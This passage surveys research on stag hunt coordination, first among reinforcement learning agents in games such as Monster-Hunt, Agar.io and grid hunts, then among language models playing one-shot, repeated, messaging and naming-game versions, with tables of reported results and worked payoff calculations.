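The policies found in this way also made useful training partners. Tang and colleagues trained an agent with several of them, without giving its policy the partner's identity, and then tested it with new partners. In Monster-Hunt, the agent made about 21 joint catches and ate 3 apples per episode with a partner trained to cooperate. With a partner that only ate apples, it made about 3 joint catches and ate 14 apples. Training an agent only with a copy of itself gives it no incentive to learn to adapt to different partners.

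### When sharing rewards selects the wrong kind of cooperation

Agar.io is an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. In Tang and colleagues' version, two learning agents that share one network hunt cells controlled by a simple script. These cells are fast, so the agents catch them more easily by surrounding them together. But hunting side by side is dangerous for the smaller agent because the larger one can eat it.

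The researchers tested standard rules, under which an agent loses points for mass that another cell eats, and aggressive rules, which have no such penalty. The table shows average rewards and the number of catches per episode made with the other agent nearby.

| Training method | Standard: reward | Standard: joint catches | Aggressive: reward | Aggressive: joint catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.03 |
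| Exploration bonus | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| Population training | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0.01 |
| Shared reward | 3.8 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 0.03 |
| Reward randomization | 4.3 | 2.0 | 8.9 | 2.0 |

Under the standard rules, sharing rewards worked nearly as well as the full method, which had selected shared rewards as its altered reward before further training. Under the aggressive rules, sharing rewards produced almost no joint hunting.

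The difference comes from the scoring. When one agent eats mass x from the other under the standard rules, it gains x and the other loses x, so their shared reward does not change. Under the aggressive rules, the eater gains x and the other loses nothing, so their shared reward rises. Agents trained on the shared reward learned to have the smaller one wait in a corner for the larger one to eat it.

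The agents did best when they were first trained without the reward for eating their partner. They learned to hunt together and earned a reward of 6.0. After further training with the original reward, they kept hunting together and also took turns feeding part of their mass to each other, which raised their reward to 8.9.

This limits how far the theorem on prosociality applies. It covers games in which every pair of strategies forms a stag hunt, so anything that moves learners away from hare moves them towards stag. Agar.io offers other ways to raise the shared reward, and the learners found one of them first. The theorem also assumes that learners start with some probability of playing each action. A joint hunt that takes many coordinated moves may have a positive probability and still never occur during training.

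Reward randomization requires the designer to know which events to reward differently. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) removed this requirement in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*. Their method trains one policy after another. If a new policy plays an episode that an earlier policy would probably have played too, the method ignores the game's rewards for that episode and rewards novelty instead. Otherwise, it uses the game's rewards. Once one policy has learned to eat apples, later policies therefore get no game reward for doing the same.

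In 20 rounds of training on Monster-Hunt, the method found apple-eating, waiting in a corner, waiting at an edge, and the best strategy, chasing the monster together. Ordinary policy gradient with restarts found only apple-eating, and so did an exploration bonus. In Escalation, the method learned in its second round of training to cooperate for as long as possible.

### A stag hunt that fails although stag is risk-dominant

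In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) kept the payoffs fixed and varied where the agents and the stag started and how the stag moved. Two agents on a 5 × 5 grid earn 25 points each for catching the stag together, 2 for reaching a plant and −1 for meeting the stag alone. Each agent can collect only one reward per episode, which makes the game as close as possible to a single choice between stag and hare.

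The researchers created eight versions by either fixing or randomizing each of the agents' starting positions, the stag's starting position and the stag's movement. A stag that does not move at random follows the nearest agent. They trained pairs of independent PPO learners five times on each version, for 4 million steps per run.

Pairs learned to hunt the stag most of the time in all four versions when it followed the agents, but in only one when it moved at random. In the other three, the pair's combined reward rarely exceeded the 4 points they could get from plants, compared with 50 for a joint catch. Training for 48 million steps with retuned settings did not help.

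Yasir and colleagues conclude that greater complexity moves learners towards the safe outcome, but their results suggest a more specific cause, the stag's movement. Agents failed in a version where only that movement was random, yet succeeded in two versions that each had two random features.

They also describe collecting plants as the risk-dominant choice, but the payoffs give

p* = (2 + 1) / (25 + 2 + 1 − 2) = 3/26,

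or about 0.12. Against a partner who plays 50/50, stag averages 12 points and hare 2, so stag is risk-dominant by a wide margin. For two agents that wander at random, however, the relevant probability is closer to 4%. Stepping on the stag is then worth about 0.04 points on average, far less than a plant.

A second experiment supports the view that these agents fail to discover the joint hunt. Yasir and colleagues trained a single policy to control both agents and maximise their combined reward. This controller had no partner to be uncertain about, but it failed in the same three versions. In the other versions, it was less consistent than the independent learners, and separate runs on the same version could end in very different strategies.

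The researchers then used a curriculum, in which agents train on an easier task first. For the first half of training, plants were worth nothing and agents lost half a point at each step. The researchers restored the original rewards for the second half, and the agents still hunted stag some of the time. When two policies trained this way played each other, they averaged between 8.4 and 15.3 points each, depending on the version. Two plant collectors averaged about 1.9.

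The researchers also paired hunters with plant collectors. Putting the measured payoffs into the formula for p* gives thresholds between 0.11 and 0.19. The hunting policy is therefore the better choice even against a partner who uses it only one time in five, so risk alone cannot explain why the original agents never learned it.

A stag that chases the agents produces more encounters, both with and without the partner present, and the payoffs determine whether that helps. This can explain why agents succeeded with a stag that follows them, even though the chase discouraged cooperation in Markov Stag Hunt. With 25 points for a joint catch and a penalty of 1, an encounter is profitable on average if the partner is present more than one time in 26. With 5 points and a penalty of 2, the partner has to be present more than two times in seven.

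### Newer tests and methods

Researchers still use these games. *VS-Bench* (2025) includes Monster-Hunt in a set of tests for AI models that read both images and text. Other recent work uses larger groups and much longer training.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced nine faster simulated environments in *SocialJax* and classified two of them as stag hunts. In Coop Mining, six agents can mine iron alone for 1 point or gold together for 8 points each. Mining gold requires two to four agents to act within three steps of one another. In Gift Refinement, five agents collect tokens worth 1 point each, and a token triples when its owner gives it away.

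The researchers varied the weight an agent gave to another agent's reward, relative to its own, when learning. A ratio of 0 is selfish, and a ratio of 1 weights both rewards equally, which makes the reward common. The table shows the average return at each ratio.

| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

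Sharing rewards succeeded in both games, which fits the view that discovery was the obstacle in Monster-Hunt. An agent can give away a token without another agent having to act at the same time, and the group immediately gains 2 points. In Coop Mining, six agents and a three-step window make accidental cooperation fairly common, and an agent that fails to mine gold loses only time.

Coop Mining is not a pure stag hunt, however. Guo and colleagues found that when enough agents mine gold, another agent can get more reward by mining the iron they leave behind. Gift Refinement is closer to a stag hunt, since giving benefits an agent only if enough others give too.

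They also compared agents that shared one network with agents that had separate networks, and the learning curves were nearly identical. In the one-round game with random starting policies, agents that share a policy have a different chance of reaching stag than agents with separate policies. That difference may matter less for neural-network agents, which all start out wandering in much the same way.

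In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study teams whose agents share a single reward. Methods such as QMIX combine the agents' separate value estimates into one estimate for the team. The researchers show that these methods can settle on a poor joint action because, once the agents prefer it, further training leads back to it.

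The proposed method trains in several rounds. After each round, it counts only the amount by which a joint action beats the one it has just settled on, and counts anything worse as zero. Suppose the hunters in the running example learn from their average reward and settle on hare, which is worth 2. In the next round, hunting stag together counts as 2 and every other outcome counts as 0. Hunting stag alone no longer carries a penalty, so the threshold falls to zero. The method outperformed existing ones on predator-prey tasks that require close coordination.

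### Telling risk from a failure of discovery

Learners can fail to reach the stag equilibrium even after catching the stag together often enough to learn what it is worth, because their partners are so unreliable that hunting stag has a low risk-adjusted value. They can also fail because they hardly ever catch the stag together, which leaves them almost no experience from which to learn its value.

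*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) equates relative overgeneralization with convergence to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In relative overgeneralization, agents judge an action by how badly it combines with their partners' current behaviour. The paper describes optimistic and lenient learning as ways to select an equilibrium rather than as better ways to learn. The risk-dominance explanation fits the first kind of failure but not the agents that Yasir and colleagues trained, which collected plants even though stag was risk-dominant.

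A designer can tell the two problems apart by counting joint catches early in training and by measuring p* with policies that can already hunt. If joint catches are common and p* is high, the problem is risk. Prosociality, optimism, a taste for risk and opponent-aware updates can help, because they change how much weight the agents give to rewards they already receive. If joint catches are almost absent and p* is low, these methods do little, because the agents have rarely or never received the reward for a joint catch. It is better to make the safe option worthless for a while, randomise the rewards, reward new strategies or start with a scripted partner that hunts.

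Many games have both problems, and one can make the other worse. In Monster-Hunt, agents learn to avoid the monster because they are penalized for meeting it alone, so they catch it together by accident less often. Replacing the penalty with a reward early in training therefore helps with both problems. When Tang and colleagues gave agents 5 points for meeting the monster, alone or together, and nothing for apples, the agents reliably learned to cooperate across random seeds.

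## How language models play stag hunts with one another

A language model usually plays a stag hunt with fixed weights. Its earlier training, mostly on other tasks, left it with some tendency to choose stag or hare when it first receives the rules. No gradient updates move it towards one equilibrium during the game, but its behaviour can still change from round to round because the text in its prompt changes.

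### A starting tendency and a growing prompt

In a typical experiment, the prompt contains the payoffs and a list of what each player has done so far. The model writes its reasoning and names an action. A program then adds the result to every player's prompt, and the next round begins. Each new match starts with an empty history. The probability that the model chooses stag in the first round, and the way this probability changes with the history, take the place of the learning rule.

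Two copies of a model that receive the same prompt have the same starting probability of hunting stag, so both begin on the same side of p*, as in symmetric self-play. Their choices can still differ, because researchers usually let models pick words partly at random. If the starting probability is 0.8, both copies hunt stag 64% of the time, both hunt hare 4% of the time, and they mismatch 32% of the time. After a mismatch, the copies still respond to any given history in the same way, but their histories now differ, because one prompt lists a lone stag hunt that earned 0 and the other lists a hare hunt that earned 3.

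Suppose each copy hunts stag with probability x if its partner has just hunted stag, and with probability y if its partner has just hunted hare. If the current probability of stag is p, the next one is xp + y(1 − p). Over many rounds it approaches

y / (1 − x + y).

With x = 0.98 and y = 0.1, this is 83%. If x falls to 0.9, it is 50%. The starting tendency matters mainly in short matches. With x = 0.9, 13% of its effect is left by round ten. With x = 1 and y = 0, each copy repeats whatever its partner did last. If two such copies mismatch once, they swap actions every round after that and average 1.5 each in the running example, less than they would earn from hare.

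### Twenty-five models and two stag hunts

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 matches. The games include the running example and a riskier version with a = 5, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 3, which raises p* from 2/3 to 3/4. Both last ten rounds. Sixteen mostly small, cheap models played one another and copies of themselves, with five matches planned for every pairing in every game. Nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against fixed strategies, such as always choosing the same option, and played once against each.

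The paper pools the stag hunts with four other coordination games and gives no separate stag rates. It reports how often the players' choices matched, which ranged from 62% to 85% across the 25 models. A pair that always hunts hare matches as often as a pair that always hunts stag, so we cannot tell from this figure which equilibrium the models reached. The study also does not measure the effect of labels, because Affonso replaced the names of the actions with neutral letters and shuffled both the letters and their order so that any preference for a label would average out.

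The large differences between developers come from ten other games, mostly prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time in these games, while GPT-5 Nano did so 1.5% of the time. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. These figures don't measure how often the models would hunt stag, because a selfish player that always defects in a one-round prisoner's dilemma would still hunt stag if it were confident enough that its partner would too.

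Affonso also measured how models respond to their partners in these ten games, which gives rough values for x and y. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. Two stag hunters with these rates would end up hunting stag only 38% of the time, even if both always started with stag. With Gemini 3 Flash's rates of 83.6% and 0.3%, they would hunt it 2% of the time. Models probably stay with a cooperative partner more reliably in a stag hunt, where leaving brings no gain. But if they rarely cooperate after a partner defects, they can still lose the stag equilibrium after a few accidents. With y at 4.5%, x has to be about 98% or higher for them to hunt stag more than two thirds of the time.

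In Affonso's data, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth rounds. This drop should not carry over to stag hunts. Players in a prisoner's dilemma have reason to defect in the last round because no punishment can follow, but in a stag hunt, stag is still the best reply to stag in the last round.

### When the partner is a copy

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) studied stag hunts more directly by giving one-round games to five models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B. With no information about their partner, the models hunted stag at high rates. The same models defected essentially every time in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model's behavior in one game is a poor predictor of its behavior in the other.

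The researchers then told each model how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own, using percentages from 0 to 100. They also propose a rule that captures much of the models' written reasoning. A player who considers switching to another action assumes that its partner will make the same switch with probability z and will otherwise keep its current action. At z = 0, the stable outcomes of a symmetric game are its symmetric Nash equilibria. At z = 1, each player asks which action it would like everyone to take, which is Roemer's Kantian question.

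In the running example, a hare hunter who considers stag expects 4z, which is more than 2 if z is above 1/2. A stag hunter who considers hare expects 2z + 3(1 − z), which never reaches 4. Under this rule, stag is stable at every level of similarity, but hare is stable only up to

z = (d − b) / (a − b).

The models did not follow the rule at low similarity. A score of zero should leave the ordinary stag hunt unchanged, yet low scores made the models less likely to hunt stag. Claude Haiku 4.5 hunted stag less often at every score below 80% than with no score, although its rate never fell below 50%. Some models may have treated a dissimilar partner as one that does the opposite, in which case a model that hunted stag would always do so alone. Kundu and colleagues found this assumption in a few of the written explanations.

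High similarity scores mattered more in the prisoner's dilemma, which the researchers gave to nine models. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated more at high scores when the researchers described the score as a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls, which was not a sensible response.

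A model might treat a copy of itself differently because of the copy's identity, or because it expects the copy to make the same choices. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, found that four older models contributed differently to a public good when playing "themselves" instead of "another AI agent". Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, separated the two explanations using more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices they expected to match their own as they did with a copy. Models therefore seem to favour copies because they expect copies to make the same choices.

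Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that their partner was running the same model, then had them play a single round without messages. The score is 0 at the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 at the best joint outcome. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types of game, including stag hunts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types. Two much smaller models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in stag hunts. In the running example, each copy would need to hunt stag with a probability of about 0.87 to score 0.7 and about 0.96 to score 0.9, both above p*.

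The experiment had no control group without information about the partner's identity, so it cannot show that this information helped. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes models that act alike by default from models that become more alike because matching is rewarded. Kundu and colleagues found high stag rates without any similarity score, which suggests that default similarity accounts for much of the result in stag hunts.

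Similarity hurts players when they need to act differently. In games that reward different choices, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, where −1 is the worst possible joint outcome. The copies had no way to decide which of them should take which role. Identifiers solve this same problem for agents that share a network.

### People in the laboratory

In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) combined data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with data from a new one that varied the payoffs more systematically. People chose stag more often when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for efficient play.

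The size of the stag basin, 1 − p*, predicted people's choices better than risk dominance did, and people hunted stag more as it grew. Risk dominance depends only on whether the basin covers more than half the line. Hare is risk-dominant in both of Affonso's games, so risk dominance does not distinguish them. The stag basin is 1/3 in one and 1/4 in the other, so basin size predicts more stag in the first.

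A larger basin of attraction for stag leads more people to choose it if they differ in how much they trust a partner. If their estimates of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, stag would be the better choice for a share 1 − p* of them, and that share would change smoothly with the payoffs. Copies of one model don't differ in this way, so if the model picks the better action for a fixed estimate of p, all the copies switch actions together when p* passes that estimate.

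In several experiments, people first tried for the efficient outcome, stag, and then drifted to the risk-dominant one as they repeated the game. Language models that play each other for only one round cannot make this shift, so their high stag rates are comparable only with people's first choices.

Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, compared older models with 30 people on 15 positions in a stag hunt on a grid. Catching a stag together was worth 5 and catching a hare was worth 1, and players had to judge from the distances whether their partner was likely to go for the stag. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Llama 3.1 70B agreed with two expert judges at 0.60 and the people at 0.07. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly answered "stag" regardless of the position. Adding a sentence to the prompt that described the player as risk-averse or risk-seeking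 produced a range of behaviour resembling the variation among people. A designer would need to change a learner's training objective to get such an effect.

### One-word messages among four hunters

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) studies a four-player hunt that succeeds only if everyone joins. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses the same game, with a payoff of 10 for a joint stag, 3 for hare and 0 for hunting stag in vain. By the formula for all-or-nothing hunts, the selfish threshold is (3/10)^(1/3), or about 0.67. If the other three players each choose at random, they all hunt stag one time in eight, so hunting stag pays 1.25 on average, compared with 3 for hare.

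Madmoun and Lahlou let each player broadcast one word before choosing. The table shows how often players hunted stag.

| Group | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs, each from one model family | 52.2% | 100% |

The models were Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024. GPT-4o and o1-preview, from the same year, also never hunted stag without messages and always did with them. Without messages, models from the same family did better, which fits the evidence on copies, but their payoffs varied widely because some groups failed to coordinate. With messages, every group earned the maximum.

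The payoffs help to explain why a single word was enough. Aumann's objection, that a promise to hunt stag carries no information, depends on c being greater than d. In the four-player game, a hare hunter earns 3 whatever the others do, so it has no selfish reason to mislead them by announcing stag. The success of messages in this game is therefore only weak evidence that they would work when c is greater than d.

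Madmoun and Lahlou's results from a public goods game support this explanation. Players could contribute tokens to a common pot, which the game multiplied, and could pay to punish one another. With a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128, because players who announced that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 458 to 480. If four players split the pot equally, as is standard, each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to its contributor when the multiplier is 1.6 and one token when it is 4, so a player gains by breaking its word only with the lower multiplier.

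El Mir and colleagues repeated the stag hunt for five rounds with messages. All four players hunted stag in 77% of rounds, and 89% of individual choices were stag. Independent choices at that rate would have produced a joint hunt in only 63% of rounds, so the failures were concentrated in certain groups or rounds. The share of stag choices fell from 98% in the first round to 85% in the last. This drift is smaller than the one seen in people, and the formula for x and y predicts it when players respond to each other's occasional failures.

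The researchers restricted which messages each player could see and varied whether the prompt told players about the restriction. The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect than the missing messages. The table shows how often all four players hunted stag, in 20 matches per setting.

| Messages visible | Players told | Players not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
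| Only the central player's (the central player sees all) | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues suggest that players who knew about the restriction began to worry about the ones they could not hear. The payoffs give little reason for this worry, since a player who trusts two neighbours needs only a 30% chance that the third player hunts stag to make hunting stag worthwhile. For the explanation to hold, players would have to doubt their neighbours too, perhaps because each neighbour also had someone it could not hear. The prompts for players who were not told about the restriction also left out the number of players, which may account for part of the difference and could explain why the rate rose even when everyone's messages were visible.

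Stag rates in these settings also differed widely between models. When players knew they could hear only two neighbours, Llama hunted stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, but DeepSeek only 8% and Mixtral 7%. Most of the models were again from 2024. Further runs with different groups included a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In these runs, the groups that did not know about the restriction still coordinated well.

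The joint hunt needs every participant, so one whose actions do not match its messages can prevent it. Some models then switch to hare permanently, while others keep hunting stag even though hare would give them a higher payoff.

### Lessons added to the prompt

Madmoun and Lahlou compared messages with a second way to encourage cooperation, a curriculum of simpler games. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson from the record of play, and the researchers placed it at the start of the next prompt. The models learned from these lessons without any change to their weights. The final test was the ten-round public goods game with punishment, so its results do not measure stag hunting.

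The full curriculum began with two short prisoner's dilemmas and then a short public goods game. Players who completed it earned an average of 154 tokens in the final test, 27% less than the 212 earned by players with no earlier games. When the researchers kept the same sequence of games but replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as to consider the options carefully, the average rose to 251, so the games themselves did not cause the drop. The lessons had summarised games in which players defected, and many players then expected defection in a game where cooperation could be profitable.

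This changed the players' starting tendency through text alone. Text could also change play in a stag hunt, where a pessimistic lesson that lowers the expected probability of stag from 0.8 to 0.6 would make hare the better reply. People seem to transfer such experience less readily. In *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, Duffy and Fehr (2014) had people play a repeated stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma with anonymous partners. Efficient play in the stag hunt did not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma, nor did inefficient play in the prisoner's dilemma carry over to the stag hunt.

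### Training language models through play

Developers can also update a model's weights using the rewards it earns in games. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that standard multi-agent reinforcement learning on a set of social dilemmas led models from several families to greedy policies. Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how an agent's actions affect others' behaviour, instead produced agents that cooperated with cooperators and punished defectors.

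*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) found that models rarely settled on a Nash equilibrium in classic games before fine-tuning, and played pure equilibria much more often after it. A stag hunt has two pure equilibria, one where everyone hunts stag and one where everyone hunts hare. Learning to play pure equilibria therefore does not determine which one the models reach, and self-interest does not have to lead them to hare.

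A language model's starting tendency could determine which equilibrium it reaches through self-play, as it does for smaller learners. That tendency comes from the model's earlier training, whereas a new network usually starts near 50/50 between stag and hare. The high stag rates in one-round games suggest that self-play could strengthen cooperation in many current models.

The four-player hunt without messages is a harder case. Groups that never hunt stag would face the same discovery problem as agents that never catch the stag on a grid. Allowing messages in early training could provide the missing experience, since players with messages already choose stag more often than the 0.67 threshold requires. But they might stop hunting stag after a designer removed the messages, if the model had learned to hunt stag only after reading that the others will.

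Even without further training, users can change which behaviour is common by switching to models that earn more. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) simulated this selection in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. When all players sat at one table, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least, although groups then reached their target less often. In larger populations facing a moderate or high risk of loss, it favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which achieved the best group outcome when playing copies of itself. The running example shows why it matters which players are compared. When one hunter of each kind shares a table, the hare hunter earns 3 and the stag hunter 0, but across many tables of matched players, stag hunters earn 4 and hare hunters 2.

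## How conventions form and change in groups of language-model agents

In a large group, an agent rarely meets the same partner twice in a row, so it can't rely on what it has learned about any one partner. It needs a convention, a pattern of behaviour that each member follows because it expects the others to. "Everyone hunts stag" and "everyone hunts hare" are both conventions. Most experiments on conventions among language models use a simpler game in which every convention is equally good.

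### The naming game

In the naming game, two randomly paired agents each choose a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran this game in groups of 24 copies of one model, with ten letters as the names. Each agent's prompt gave the rules, along with the choices and points from its last five interactions. It described a game with a single partner and did not mention a group.

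The researchers tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, the agents in a group came to use the same letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so by about round 15. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, at a similar speed, and so did groups that chose from all 26 letters.

When agents could choose only between the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a first match. After a first mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. Two such agents could get stuck swapping letters if they played only each other. In a group, they move on to other partners, and the more common letter produces more matches, so more agents keep it.

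### A preference that appears only in the group

The table shows how often single agents chose M before they had any history, and how many of 40 groups settled on M.

| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |

None of the single agents had a statistically clear preference, yet every Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 group chose M. The evidence is weaker for Claude, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

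The preference comes from how agents respond to their history. After two mismatches in which it had played M and then Q, Llama 3.1 returned to M 85% of the time. After two mismatches in which it had played Q and then M, it returned to Q only 45% of the time. By their third interaction, agents chose M 56% of the time overall, and further matches on M increased M's lead.

Such a small difference matters because the threshold formula gives p* = 1/2 when a = d = 100 and b = c = −50. Agents that start at 50/50 are therefore on the boundary between the two basins of attraction, so a slight asymmetry is enough to determine where they end up.

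In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied much larger groups. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words in each of 1,365 possible memory states, then simulated agents that followed these probabilities. Small groups could settle on either word because a few early matches often decided the outcome. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

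Models with similar individual tendencies could produce opposite conventions. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his". Some groups even settled on the word their members had initially chosen less often. Testing a single agent is therefore not enough to predict what a group of its copies will do.

### What it takes to overturn a convention

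Flint Ashery and colleagues also added a committed minority of agents that always used the other letter. In a group of 48 Llama 3 agents, one committed agent was enough to overturn a convention of using Q, but overturning M took six. In groups of 24 Llama 2 agents, it took 11 and 16. The share required ranged from 2% to 67%, compared with about 25% in an experiment with people. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started with Q switched to M without any committed agents.

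A minority can succeed although p* is 1/2 because agents remember only a few interactions. Suppose each agent uses the name that most of its last five partners used. In a large group, some agents will by chance meet three committed agents in five interactions and adopt the new name, which makes it more common for everyone else. If f is the committed share and x is the probability that a partner uses the new name, x settles where

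x = f + (1 − f) × P(at least three of five partners use the new name).

When f is above about 17%, the only solution is x = 1, so the whole group switches.

In the running example, the same calculation implies that a stag convention is much easier to end than a hare convention. An agent with this memory should hunt stag only if at least four of its last five partners did, because three out of five is below p* = 2/3. About 3% of agents committed to hare would then be enough to end a stag convention, while ending a hare convention would take about 40% committed to stag. These figures apply to agents that respond only to payoffs. The thresholds for language models could be higher or lower, as the naming game shows.

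The mistake rate in the naming game also depends on the convention. After two matches on M, Llama 3.1 chose Q 0.1% of the time, but after two matches on Q it chose M 1.1% of the time. Bergin and Lipman showed that this kind of difference can decide which convention lasts.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that the share of agents needed to overturn a convention depends on which convention is in place, which one would replace it and how large the group is. For one pair of conventions, a few per cent of agents were enough to switch the group from one to the other, but the reverse switch took a majority.

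Which agents can meet also affects how conventions form and change. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents on different networks. Agents with only four fixed partners each took up to 12 times as long to agree as when everyone could meet everyone. The network rarely changed which word the agents settled on. For most models, a smaller minority could overturn a convention when the network limited who could meet, so tests in which everyone can meet everyone may overstate a group's stability.

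Ellison's model of agents in a circle gave the opposite result for speed, because fixed neighbours helped the risk-dominant action spread. In the naming game, neither word is risk-dominant, so neighbourhoods that have agreed on different words can keep using them for a long time. Fixed partners did help in one case. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "young" and "old" always agreed when each had four fixed partners, but never when everyone could meet everyone. They also failed to agree when the researchers reshuffled partners before every interaction.

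### Whether the models already know the answer

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be reproducing research in their training data. They showed the naming-game prompt to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the right strategy, and many predicted that play would converge on one choice.

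In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out that the models believed they were playing with a single partner. If every pair kept the first name that worked, different pairs would keep different names and the group would never agree. Prior knowledge also doesn't explain why different models prefer different names, or why a committed minority can overturn a convention that already works.

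The reply is convincing for the naming game, where the research literature does not favour any particular name. It is less convincing for the stag hunt, because a model's training data may include many statements that hunting stag together is the better outcome. High stag rates could therefore partly reflect prior exposure to the game.

An independent test supports the basic finding but changes part of the explanation. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran five social experiments on twelve open-weight models and varied details of the prompt. Convention formation was the only result he judged robust. In his main version, however, all agents saw the ten names in the same order, and they agreed largely because they already favoured the same names. When he gave each agent its own order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5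 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth.

Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list for every agent at every interaction, so a shared order can't explain their results. But Bin Tareaf's test shows how an incidental feature of a shared prompt can coordinate a group, and such a feature can also move a group in the wrong direction. In his repeated prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A change of that size in a stag hunt could move every copy of a model across p* at once.

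### Ten hunters who can watch one another

The naming game shows how a group selects one of several equally good conventions, but it can't test whether a group would select a better convention over a safer one, because a equals d and neither name is safer. Testing that requires a game with unequal equilibria, such as the ten-agent stag hunt in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*. An agent that hunts stag gets 20 if all ten agents hunt stag and 0 otherwise, while an agent that hunts hare always gets 12.

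The agents were copies of one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and played for 20 rounds. After each round, every agent learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many agents had chosen hare. The researchers also added links that let an agent see the past actions of particular others. They varied the number of links from none to 90, which let every agent see all the others' past actions, and ran 12 groups in each setting.

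The researchers measured each group's total payoff, with each round worth 5% less than the one before. A group that always hunts stag earns about 2,566, and one that always hunts hare earns about 1,540. Groups averaged 2,082 without links and 2,408 with all 90 links, but there was no statistically clear trend. When they compared individual groups, those without links did better slightly more often, so a few failures probably lowered their average. Rearranging a fixed number of links had no clear effect either.

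The links did affect individual choices. An agent whose visible peers had all just hunted stag was about 66 percentage points more likely to hunt it than one whose visible peers had all hunted hare, after controlling for the agent's own last action and those of the agents it couldn't see. Copying was stronger in the stag hunt than in the paper's other five games. In a game where agents contributed to a public good, copying spread low contributions, and the group's payoff fell from 9,299 without links to 5,514 with all of them.

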